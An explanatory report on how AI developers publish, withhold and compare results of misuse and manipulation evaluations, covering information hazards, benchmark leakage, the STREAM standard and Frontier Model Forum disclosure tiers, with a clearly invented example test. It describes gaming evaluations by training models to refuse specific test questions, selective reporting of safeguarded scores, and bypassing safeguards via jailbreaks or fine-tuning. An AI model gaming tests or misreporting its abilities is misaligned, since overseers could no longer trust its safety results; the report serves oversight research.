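# Publishing the results of AI manipulation and misuse evaluations: what is disclosed, withheld and compared

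## What an evaluation result is and how publishing it can do harm

AI companies, government institutes, non-profit organisations and university groups test large AI models for dangerous abilities. A misuse evaluation measures how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A manipulation evaluation measures whether a model tries to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, or whether such attempts succeed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on such tests, describes a game called Make-me-say that Google DeepMind was then developing. In this game, the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a word the researchers chose beforehand.

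Developers usually publish some of their findings with a new model, in a model report (also called a system card or model card) that describes the model's tests and risks. Deciding how much to include is difficult because the details that let outside scientists check a safety claim can also help someone misuse the model.

### The parts of an evaluation result

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model, Model B, could help a person with little training fix a failed laboratory experiment, because it worries that a would-be weapons maker would need that help. It writes 120 troubleshooting questions and gives them to the model and to 30 biologists. The test and its numbers are fictional, but a real one would have the same parts.

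| Part | In the invented test | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can Model B troubleshoot laboratory work as well as a trained biologist? | Which claim the test can support |
| Threat model | A small group with a harmful aim and no experienced biologist | How the score relates to harm in the world |
| Test items | The 120 questions and their answer key | Whether the questions are relevant and hard |
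| Prompts and elicitation | The instructions, tools and extra training that the testers used to bring out the model's best performance | Whether a determined user could get more out of it |
| Model identity | Model B, in a version from one month before launch | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| Safeguards | Off in the main run, on in a second run | Which of the two situations a score describes |
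| Raw outputs | The model's written answers | Whether the grading was fair |
| Scores | 61% with safeguards off, 4% with them on | How well the model did |
| Baseline | Biologists 48%, the older Model A 35% | Whether 61% is high |
| Interpretation | "Model B would not give a beginner serious help" | What the company concludes, and acts on |

The 61% means little without the other rows. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and testers call scores without them pre-mitigation and scores with them post-mitigation. Model B's 4% reflects ordinary use, while its 61% shows what a user could get by bypassing the refusals. If the testers spent only an afternoon on their prompts, a patient user might reach 75%. Readers would interpret the biologists' 48% differently if the biologists had ten minutes per question and no reference books. People can also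 disagree about the last row. The company finds its figures reassuring because answering questions is very different from laboratory work, but a sceptic could point out that Model B beat the biologists.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separated data hazards, where specific content is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous because a capable reader can work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps an imitator.

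*Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists four kinds of hazardous material that testing produces: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous. Other people could train their own models on a dataset of dangerous questions and answers. Prompts that draw a hidden ability out of one model may work on similar models, and the paper urges particular caution where finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Even a score published without further detail may show a weapons programme that an approach works. A company that learns from rivals'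 scores that it is falling behind may also rush its own launch and spend less time on safety.

The harm a disclosure does depends on who reads it and what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or lack the skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most are those who can use the information but would not have found it themselves. Defenders gain if a remedy exists and can spread easily. This is more often true of software, where programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, than of biology, where some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing is justified because another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision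 they would want the whole field to adopt.

A finding about a software flaw often becomes much safer to publish once a fix is out. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave technical details for some of the flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, but only for flaws that already had patches. A finding about how a model helps with a pathogen may never become safer to publish in this way.

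### Attention hazards

Publishing a result can also do harm when it contains nothing new. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already in the open literature. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and experts who publicly discuss the worst vulnerabilities help them find an effective one faster.

An April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, shows how this can happen. Pita and Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quote him as saying of biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". This is only one message, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to a 1995 attack in Japan. Still, it is rare to have an adversary's own account of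 where an idea came from.

Conspicuous secrecy can have the same effect. An adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer that publishes its virology scores every year and then leaves them out gives readers reason to suspect that the missing scores are significant.

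A detail that is harmless in one report can be hazardous in another. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts the parts of a biology test by how widely they should circulate. The brief generally favours naming the models tested, but makes an exception for a model that readily produces harmful information and has poor safeguards, because naming it would show people who want to misuse AI which model to use.

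### How a published test loses its value

Publishing the questions can make the test unreliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, which tends to include question sets posted online. If the answer key to the invented test got into the training data of a later Model C, Model C would look more dangerous than it is. If the developer trained Model C to refuse those 120 questions in particular, it would look safer, though it might still fully answer a slightly different question. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compares this kind of deliberate training to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and suggests that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

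*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in 20 well-known, non-hazardous benchmarks. Researchers gave benchmark questions to four public base models, which have had only their first, broad round of training, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and it dropped from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The penalty is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions unaided, but the reversal shows that a ranking can depend on leaked answers.

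Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test's questions private closes only one route by which answers reach a model. The model may have read the papers on which the questions were based, or later reports that revealed the outcome. It may have practised on so many questions of one pattern that it can answer a new one without reasoning. An agent with internet access may look the answer up during the test. The people who wrote the test cannot rule out this last problem for those who use it, because it depends on the particular run and not on the question set.

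### What withholding costs

Publishing less can also do harm, mostly to people outside the company. If the company in the example published only "61%" and its reassuring conclusion, nobody could tell whether the questions were relevant or the biologists well chosen. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, find that real reports often omit basic details of method. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which described a controlled trial of AI assistance in planning and acquiring bioweapons. They write that such a trial can be very informative, but its value may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinise how it was done. On *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, companies scored 32% for information about risks, less than for capabilities.

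Withholding results also makes it harder to prepare. Governments and other outsiders use published results to judge how soon a dangerous ability will arrive, and so how long they have to build safeguards. They need this information most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the developer often cannot take back. Without the evidence, officials may also be more cautious than the danger warrants.

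Companies can also abuse secrecy, since readers cannot tell whether a company withheld a result because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They present the case as a warning and do not accuse AI developers of anything similar. They do describe a milder practice in which some reports give results only for models with safeguards on. In the invented test, that would mean publishing the 4% and omitting the 61%. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an entry for this "file-drawer" risk, where evaluators state what kept results from publication and how they dealt with selective reporting. Another entry covers their policy on information hazards.

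### GPT-2 and the first release proposals

AI researchers debated the risks of releasing models before they debated the risks of publishing test results. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs of text, and declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, where researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. OpenAI released the model in stages that year, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

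The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected within weeks that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but had given researchers only a bullet-point list of risks, with no analysis that anyone could test. EFF also thought the analogy to computer security failed, because GPT-2 had no vendor who could issue a patch and OpenAI had set no date for full release. Shevlane and Dafoe also distrusted the analogy but drew nearly the opposite lesson. They observed that supporters of openness had borrowed their best arguments from computer security, where a quick fix usually exists, and concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI.

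Later events did not fully settle the debate over withholding GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. It attributes the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the launch. This was a mild attention hazard among people who showed little understanding of the technology. The monitoring could not detect activity by well-resourced groups such as state agencies, so the absence of visible harm is weak evidence about them.

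*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, July 2019) argues that researchers can vary what they release, when, and to whom. Synthetic media are audio, video, images and text that a computer has generated or altered. Researchers can publish a running system, the code alone, or a paper with more or less detail. They can wait for a fixed period or for an outside event, and they can restrict access to people they have vetted. The paper recommends no single policy and acknowledges that restriction can concentrate power in a few research groups and alarm the public unnecessarily. It also notes that remedies can conflict, since avoiding press coverage limits an attention hazard, but public concern may be what pushes telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake.

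### From releasing models to releasing findings

With GPT-2, the danger came from the model itself, and the findings about it helped to justify its release. OpenAI published test results with the full version, including a survey in which people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version. The small difference made the company more willing to release the full model.

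In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners for defensive security work, but it published a 244-page system card, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in the institute's own tests. The research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen public cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploiting known flaws. Most readers could not try the model, so they had to rely on these published findings.

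Published findings are in some respects harder to control than models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or switch it off, but it cannot take back a finding once it is published. The claims that spread most widely are comparisons, such as that a model is more dangerous than the last one or safer than a competitor's.

Releasing a model and publishing a comparison are separate decisions. A release gate determines whether a model ships. Anthropic applied one to Mythos Preview when, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), it refused to release the model publicly until safeguards existed for its most dangerous capabilities. A comparison gate is a condition a result must meet before it is published as a comparison between models, versions or baselines. The term is a convenient label, not an established standard.

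In the invented test, suppose Model A scored its 35% on an older set of 90 questions, without tools. Printing that beside Model B's 61% would suggest a large gain in ability, when some of the gap may come from the tools and the new questions. A comparison gate would require the company to run Model A again on the same 120 questions with the same tools, or else publish the 61% without the comparison. The gate doesn't determine whether the company releases Model B. The company might hold Model B back because of the 61% alone, or release it with good safeguards while the comparison is still unfit to publish.

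## What a report must disclose for its result to be checked

Readers can check a result only if the developer explains how its testers produced it. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists what that explanation should contain for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, a description of what earns full credit, and a sample answer for an invented report.

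McCaslin and colleagues require the information to appear in the model report itself, so that readers can find all the evidence in one document. A developer that uses a published benchmark and leaves out the human experts' scores gets no credit for them, even though the benchmark's original paper reports them.

### The six groups of criteria

Three criteria deal with threat relevance. The developer must say which ability the test measures and what kind of attacker it is worried about, what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and what a typical question looks like. Without this, readers can't tell how relevant the test is to a real attack. In one of the example answers, an invented company commits in advance to treating a score below 60% as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has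 the skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or planning, or whether a general summary was enough to earn a mark. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, which OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

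Nine criteria cover how the testers built and scored the test, although three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. The developer must give the number of questions and the answer format, say who wrote and checked the answer key, and explain how the graders worked and how often they agreed. Without these details, readers can't judge how hard the test was or how far to trust the marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously.

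A test's answer format can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory protocols, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran the harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI stated which version it used but did not explain how that choice might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

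The three elicitation criteria cover which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get round them, and what prompts, tools and computing time they gave the model. Without these details, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and the testers keep the best of five answers. If experts averaged 62%, as in another of the examples, the developer could truthfully describe this model as either below or above expert level. Because some of the testing details could help an attacker, a developer may leave them out without losing marks if an independent party has seen them and vouches for the work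 in the report.

For model performance, STREAM requires suitable summary scores, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and the results of any important variations in the set-up. Without the uncertainty and the number of runs, readers can't tell a real difference from chance. An average alone can mislead, since one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. Reporting the variations makes it harder for a company to publish only the run that suits it.

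Five criteria concern the baseline. A developer that tested people must report how many took part, their qualifications and scores, how it recruited them, and what time, resources and incentives they had. A developer that didn't must explain why and offer another comparison. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. A baseline can also exaggerate danger if the experts are rushed or poorly motivated and score too low.

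The last five criteria cover interpretation, and a developer can answer them once for the whole report. They ask:

- what the company concluded, and which tests mattered most to the conclusion
- what results would have changed its mind, and whether it recorded this in advance
- how much better the model might do in the next three to six months
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
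- whether anyone involved disagreed.

If these answers are missing, readers can't tell whether any result would have led the company to a different conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, arguing that their models' results often look strong and that the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety.

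### How graders use the standard

A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and zero otherwise. The half-points credit companies for useful but incomplete disclosure. The grader repeats this scoring for every chemical or biological benchmark in the report, except for the interpretation criteria. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all the criteria.

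The grade covers only how well a company reports its test. A badly designed test could get full marks if the company described it thoroughly, while a careful test with a one-line summary would get almost none. A high grade means only that outsiders have enough information to find any flaws themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

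None of the three reports from spring 2025 came close to meeting every criterion. For any single benchmark, the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report no more than 5 of 19. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The reports had different gaps, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Taking the best mark any report earned on each criterion, Reed and colleagues found 16 of 23 at least partly met and 8 fully met. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

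These grades involve judgement, and all three graders had helped to write STREAM. Two of them graded most of the tests independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They had picked some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the typical report would probably have scored lower.

STREAM's first version leaves out other kinds of testing. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend it to cyberattacks or to AI that improves itself. Human uplift studies, which compare how people do on a task with and without AI help, would take more work to cover. For these studies, McCaslin and colleagues point to the reporting rules for medical trials and advise developers to explain how they chose the task and how it differs from a real attack. For example, participants may have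 worked for days when a real group would have months, or made a harmless substitute for a pathogen.

Government bodies have published more general advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out an international network's advice for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on any subject.

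### Why scores with and without safeguards are both needed

STREAM asks developers to say which safeguards were active in each test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that companies should test models with and without safeguards and report both results. It defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to be capable and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without safeguards. In that case they have to make a "helpful-only" version for the test.

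Attackers can get past safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training), with fine-tuning (extra training, which some companies sell as a service), or by stealing the model. The post-mitigation score is only a lower bound on the harm they could do, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues describe four possible pairs of results.

| Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards | Decision the pair supports |
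|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | The company can probably release the model in any form, including as a download |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may still be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | The company may offer restricted access on its own servers, but should not let people download the model. It should guard against theft, and allow fine-tuning only once its safeguards are highly reliable |
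| Dangerous ability | Often complies | The company should not release the model in any form until it has stronger safeguards |

Model B scored 61% with safeguards off and 4% with them on. If 61% counts as dangerous, the two scores together support restricted access. A reader who saw only the 4% could not rule out that the model was harmless and safe for anyone to download, while one who saw only the 61% would not know whether the company should sell access at all.

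A model can score higher with safeguards than without them, as happened in two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also make it less capable. The score without safeguards may therefore not be the worst case, which is another reason to publish both.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both conditions:

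- Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on. It wrote that the model refused more often than earlier ones, but gave no rate. Customers could also fine-tune the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove.
- Meta gave one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, saying that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users. It did not say which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity tests, models that it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests.
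- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and published no results with safeguards on.
- OpenAI compared both conditions for o1, with figures and a description of its methods. Bowen and colleagues hold this up as a precedent for the industry.

The omission matters most for Llama 3.1, because Meta let people download the model and they could remove its safeguards. Outside testers did not supply the missing information, since they mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because the companies had not given them any other version.

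### Reports since then

In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published in July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails. According to the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published that November, Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which answers one of STREAM's questions about elicitation, but it did no chemical testing.

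Some outside testers now get access to models with fewer safeguards. In April 2026 SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The model exceeded every expert human score on SecureBio's question-based tests. Its results on SecureBio's longer, task-based tests were strong but less conclusive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives several of the details that STREAM requires, for general safety tests as well as chemical and biological ones. OpenAI names the tests that it ran without system-level safeguards, prints 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests, and warns that scores in older reports are generally not comparable. The jailbreak tests fall between "with" and "without" safeguards, because OpenAI removed the filters that protect the model in normal use but left its safety training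 intact. A developer that writes "without safeguards" therefore needs to say whether it removed the filters, the refusal training or both.

The post-mitigation score also matters more now because companies have changed their safety claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities and began saying that their strongest models might have them, but that safeguards would prevent misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. For such models, readers mainly need to know how well the safeguards held and how hard the testers tried to break them. STREAM covers the testers' effort in part of one criterion, which asks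 for details such as the hours spent and the number of methods tried.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading 2026 reports. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts also want the leading companies to set measurable risk thresholds, which is similar to STREAM's requirement that developers say what would have changed their conclusions.

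These grades can't be read as STREAM scores because only one of the six risk-assessment indicators directly concerns how openly a company describes its elicitation. On others, a company scores higher for running human trials, bringing in outside testers or paying people who report flaws. Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of the 2026 reports, so it is hard to say how much the reporting itself has improved. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) examines eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It treats them as an important public record, but notes that the evidence that matters most to a decision may remain inside the company.

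Reports on ordinary benchmarks often omit basic details too. *Evaluation Cards* covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher left out at least one basic setting that others would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside tester both published results for the same test, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers almost none. Information hazards can't explain most of these omissions, because most of the benchmarks aren't dangerous.

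### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose that the company in the invented example also sells a smaller model, Model B Mini, and that its report says only: "The model performed below expert level." A version written to STREAM's criteria could read like this:

> We are concerned that Model B Mini could help a small group without an experienced biologist fix failed laboratory work while making a biological weapon. We gave it 120 short-answer troubleshooting questions. A typical one describes a failed attempt to copy harmless bacterial DNA and asks for the most likely cause, and the model correctly answered that the temperature was wrong. The test does not measure hands-on skill. Before we began, we told a government institute that we would take a score below 40% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, and a higher score as a reason to test further. Two microbiologists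 with doctorates wrote the answer key and two others checked it. Three more, hired through a university, marked every answer right or wrong without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and the majority decided. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83, where 1 is perfect). We tested the released version and a copy trained not to refuse, giving both web search and spending 80 hours improving the prompts. The copy averaged 31% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 28–34%), with a best run of 36%. Without web search it averaged 27%. The released version scored 2%, and 5% after we spent 60 hours trying to bypass its safeguards. Thirty biologists with doctorates averaged 48% (43–53%). We recruited them through two universities and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high scores. Each answered 30 randomly chosen questions, with up to 15 minutes per question and internet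 access but no AI. We conclude that the model would not give a beginner expert-level help, and we are releasing it with our standard safeguards. This test was our main evidence, and a score above 40% for the copy would have delayed the release. We expect better prompts and tools to add about five points within six months, which would bring the model close to that line. The safety team had nine days to consider the results. One of its six members argued that a written test was too weak to support our conclusion, and the head of safety reviewed this objection before approving the release.

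Full marks would also require the prompts and technical settings, which the company could list once for all its tests. The conclusion is the same as in the original sentence, but readers can now dispute it. They might think 40% is too generous a threshold, or that the biologists would have done better with an hour per question. The original sentence would also have been true of a model that scored one point below the biologists after an afternoon's testing.

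### The cost of full reporting

The rewritten passage is more than 50 times as long as the original, and a company may run a dozen such tests. Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and several in-house teams and outside contractors may be working on the tests at once. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret results before a release. A safety team with a week left could reasonably prefer to run more tests rather than describe the ones it has already run.

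McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM mostly asks for facts that the testers already have. They wrote model answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template. The developer completes the first part once, covering what all the tests share, such as the threat model and the standard prompts. The second part covers each test separately. A company can reuse the threat descriptions in its published safety policy, and outside testers can fill in the sections on the tests they built. McCaslin and colleagues think a clear list might save time, because teams would no longer have to work out what to include.

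There is some evidence against relying on templates. According to *Evaluation Cards*, evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation, partly because filling in another form repeats work already done for the model report. The project's system instead collects information automatically from published results and benchmark descriptions. This saves work, but it can't recover anything the developer never published, such as the hours its staff spent on prompts or a disagreement in the safety team.

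The argument for a template is strongest for simple facts. Stating the number of questions, or copying the expert scores from a benchmark's original paper, takes minutes, yet Reed and colleagues found reports that omitted even these. Recruiting 30 biologists or running a test ten times takes much more work. STREAM does not strictly require the most demanding work. A developer can still get full marks without a human baseline if it gives a well-supported reason and another useful comparison, and it can explain why it did not try alternative set-ups.

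A company can also add some information after release. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra report on 3 September 2026 and corrected a set of health scores on 22 September, after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. Late additions are less useful to anyone who has to decide at launch whether to rely on the model. And a company that did not write down before testing what score would change its mind can't make that commitment once it knows the score.

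## Which details are withheld, and how that is decided

Some of the details that STREAM asks for could also help an attacker, so testers need a way to decide which to withhold. On 18 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a preliminary scheme for tests of biological misuse, based on discussions with experts. The scheme sorts the parts of a test by who should see them: the public, a trusted network, or only the few people who need the information to prevent harm.

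### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The trusted network includes government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and outside organisations that help arrange the exchange. The private tier usually consists of the model's developer, its evaluators and, where appropriate, national security agencies.

| Who should see it | What normally belongs there | What belongs there unless the result changes the decision |
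|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of the method, background of any human participants, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks | Names of the models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| A trusted network | Detailed test methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation techniques |
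| Private | Training data, private test sets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

The Forum advises testers to share a detail more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. STREAM favors disclosure, with only a limited exception for sensitive elicitation details. Both still call for publishing the research question, an outline of the method, the human baseline and a sample question. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belong to the Forum, yet none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 included a sample question.

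The schemes conflict over human uplift studies. The Forum would keep these studies' detailed methods private or within the trusted network, so most third parties could not give them the scrutiny that McCaslin and colleagues want.

### When the result changes the decision

Testers may have to move the items in the right-hand column once they know the result. A sample question is normally public, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out, but it belongs in a more restricted tier if it would still be hazardous. The main findings, including the model's accuracy and its risk level with and without safeguards, are normally public too, but a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish. The trusted network normally receives the full threat model, but the Forum would keep it mostly private if the potential harm is very large.

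The guidance on naming models is harder to apply. The Forum says that testers should name a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk. A public model with a dangerous weakness falls under both this rule and the Forum's exception for vulnerable models, and the Forum does not say which takes priority.

Testers can share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time (the Forum gives 12 months as an example). Until then, they can tell the trusted network that a model has a weakness, as long as they don't reveal the model or the method.

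The time limit resembles disclosure deadlines in computer security, which work partly because an outside researcher will publish whether or not the software maker is ready. In AI testing, the developer has often found the weakness in its own model, so no outsider is holding it to the date. A time limit is also riskier for open-weight models, because a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded may be just as exploitable after 12 months.

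### The disagreement over elicitation

The Forum reports that its experts disagreed about whether testers should publish their elicitation techniques, which it calls model enhancements. Many were in favor, but others worried that this would help people misuse the model, and there was not enough consensus to put the techniques in the public tier. The Forum suggests that testers could publish a more general description, such as how many hours they spent or that they gave the model tools.

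Reporting how long testers worked but withholding their techniques gives readers part of what they need. A reader who learns that testers spent 80 hours on their prompts can rule out a hasty test, but can't tell whether the testers tried the methods a determined attacker would try. Hours are also a poor measure of skill, since an experienced tester may get more out of a model in one day than a beginner does in two weeks. Publishing the full techniques would resolve these doubts, but misusers would want to copy them.

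### Claims of inability and claims of danger

Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a developer should disclose more in every category when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers did not find the ability, the details of their test should be of little use to an attacker. Outsiders also need those details to check the claim.

A company that wrongly concludes that its model is harmless may release it with light safeguards, which puts the public at risk. Wrongly concluding that the model is dangerous mostly costs the company sales, though an exaggerated warning can also mislead governments and attract people who want to misuse AI.

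The argument holds only if the test was good. If the model scored low only because the testers elicited its abilities poorly, the published details could describe a dangerous task that the model can perform. But outside scrutiny would also be most useful in that case. Testers can reduce this conflict by publishing how they ran the test while keeping the hazardous questions private.

The Forum says that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall risk level. The public would then get less evidence about models as they became more dangerous. Since March 2025, several companies have stopped claiming that their strongest models lack dangerous biological abilities, so this exception now covers many of the models that people most want to know about.

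### One invented test with two results

The invented company's 120 troubleshooting questions illustrate how the tiers work. Model B Mini scored 31% with its refusals trained away, below the 40% line the company had set in advance. The larger Model B scored 61% without safeguards, above both that line and the biologists' 48%. Suppose that further tests convince the company that Model B has crossed its danger threshold, and that the testers find a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the model's safeguards.

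| Detail | Model B Mini, low score | Model B, threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Public, beside the biologists' score | The company may publish only the overall risk level, with and without safeguards |
| Sample question | Public, using a harmless example | Public only if the example gives nothing away |
| Elicitation | Hours and general approach in public, and more detail if the company accepts the argument about claims of inability | Hours and general approach in public at most, with the techniques going to the trusted network |
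| Threat model | One sentence in public, full version to the trusted network | One sentence in public, full version to the trusted network or mostly private |
| The 120 questions and answer key | Private | Private |
| The wording that defeats the safeguards | Not applicable | Private until the company fixes it or a set time passes |

The Model B Mini report gives readers enough detail to dispute the company's conclusions. They might object that the 40% threshold is too high, or that the testers stopped working on their prompts too soon. Because the Model B report gives only a risk level, its readers are left to decide whether to trust the company or any outsider who has seen more.

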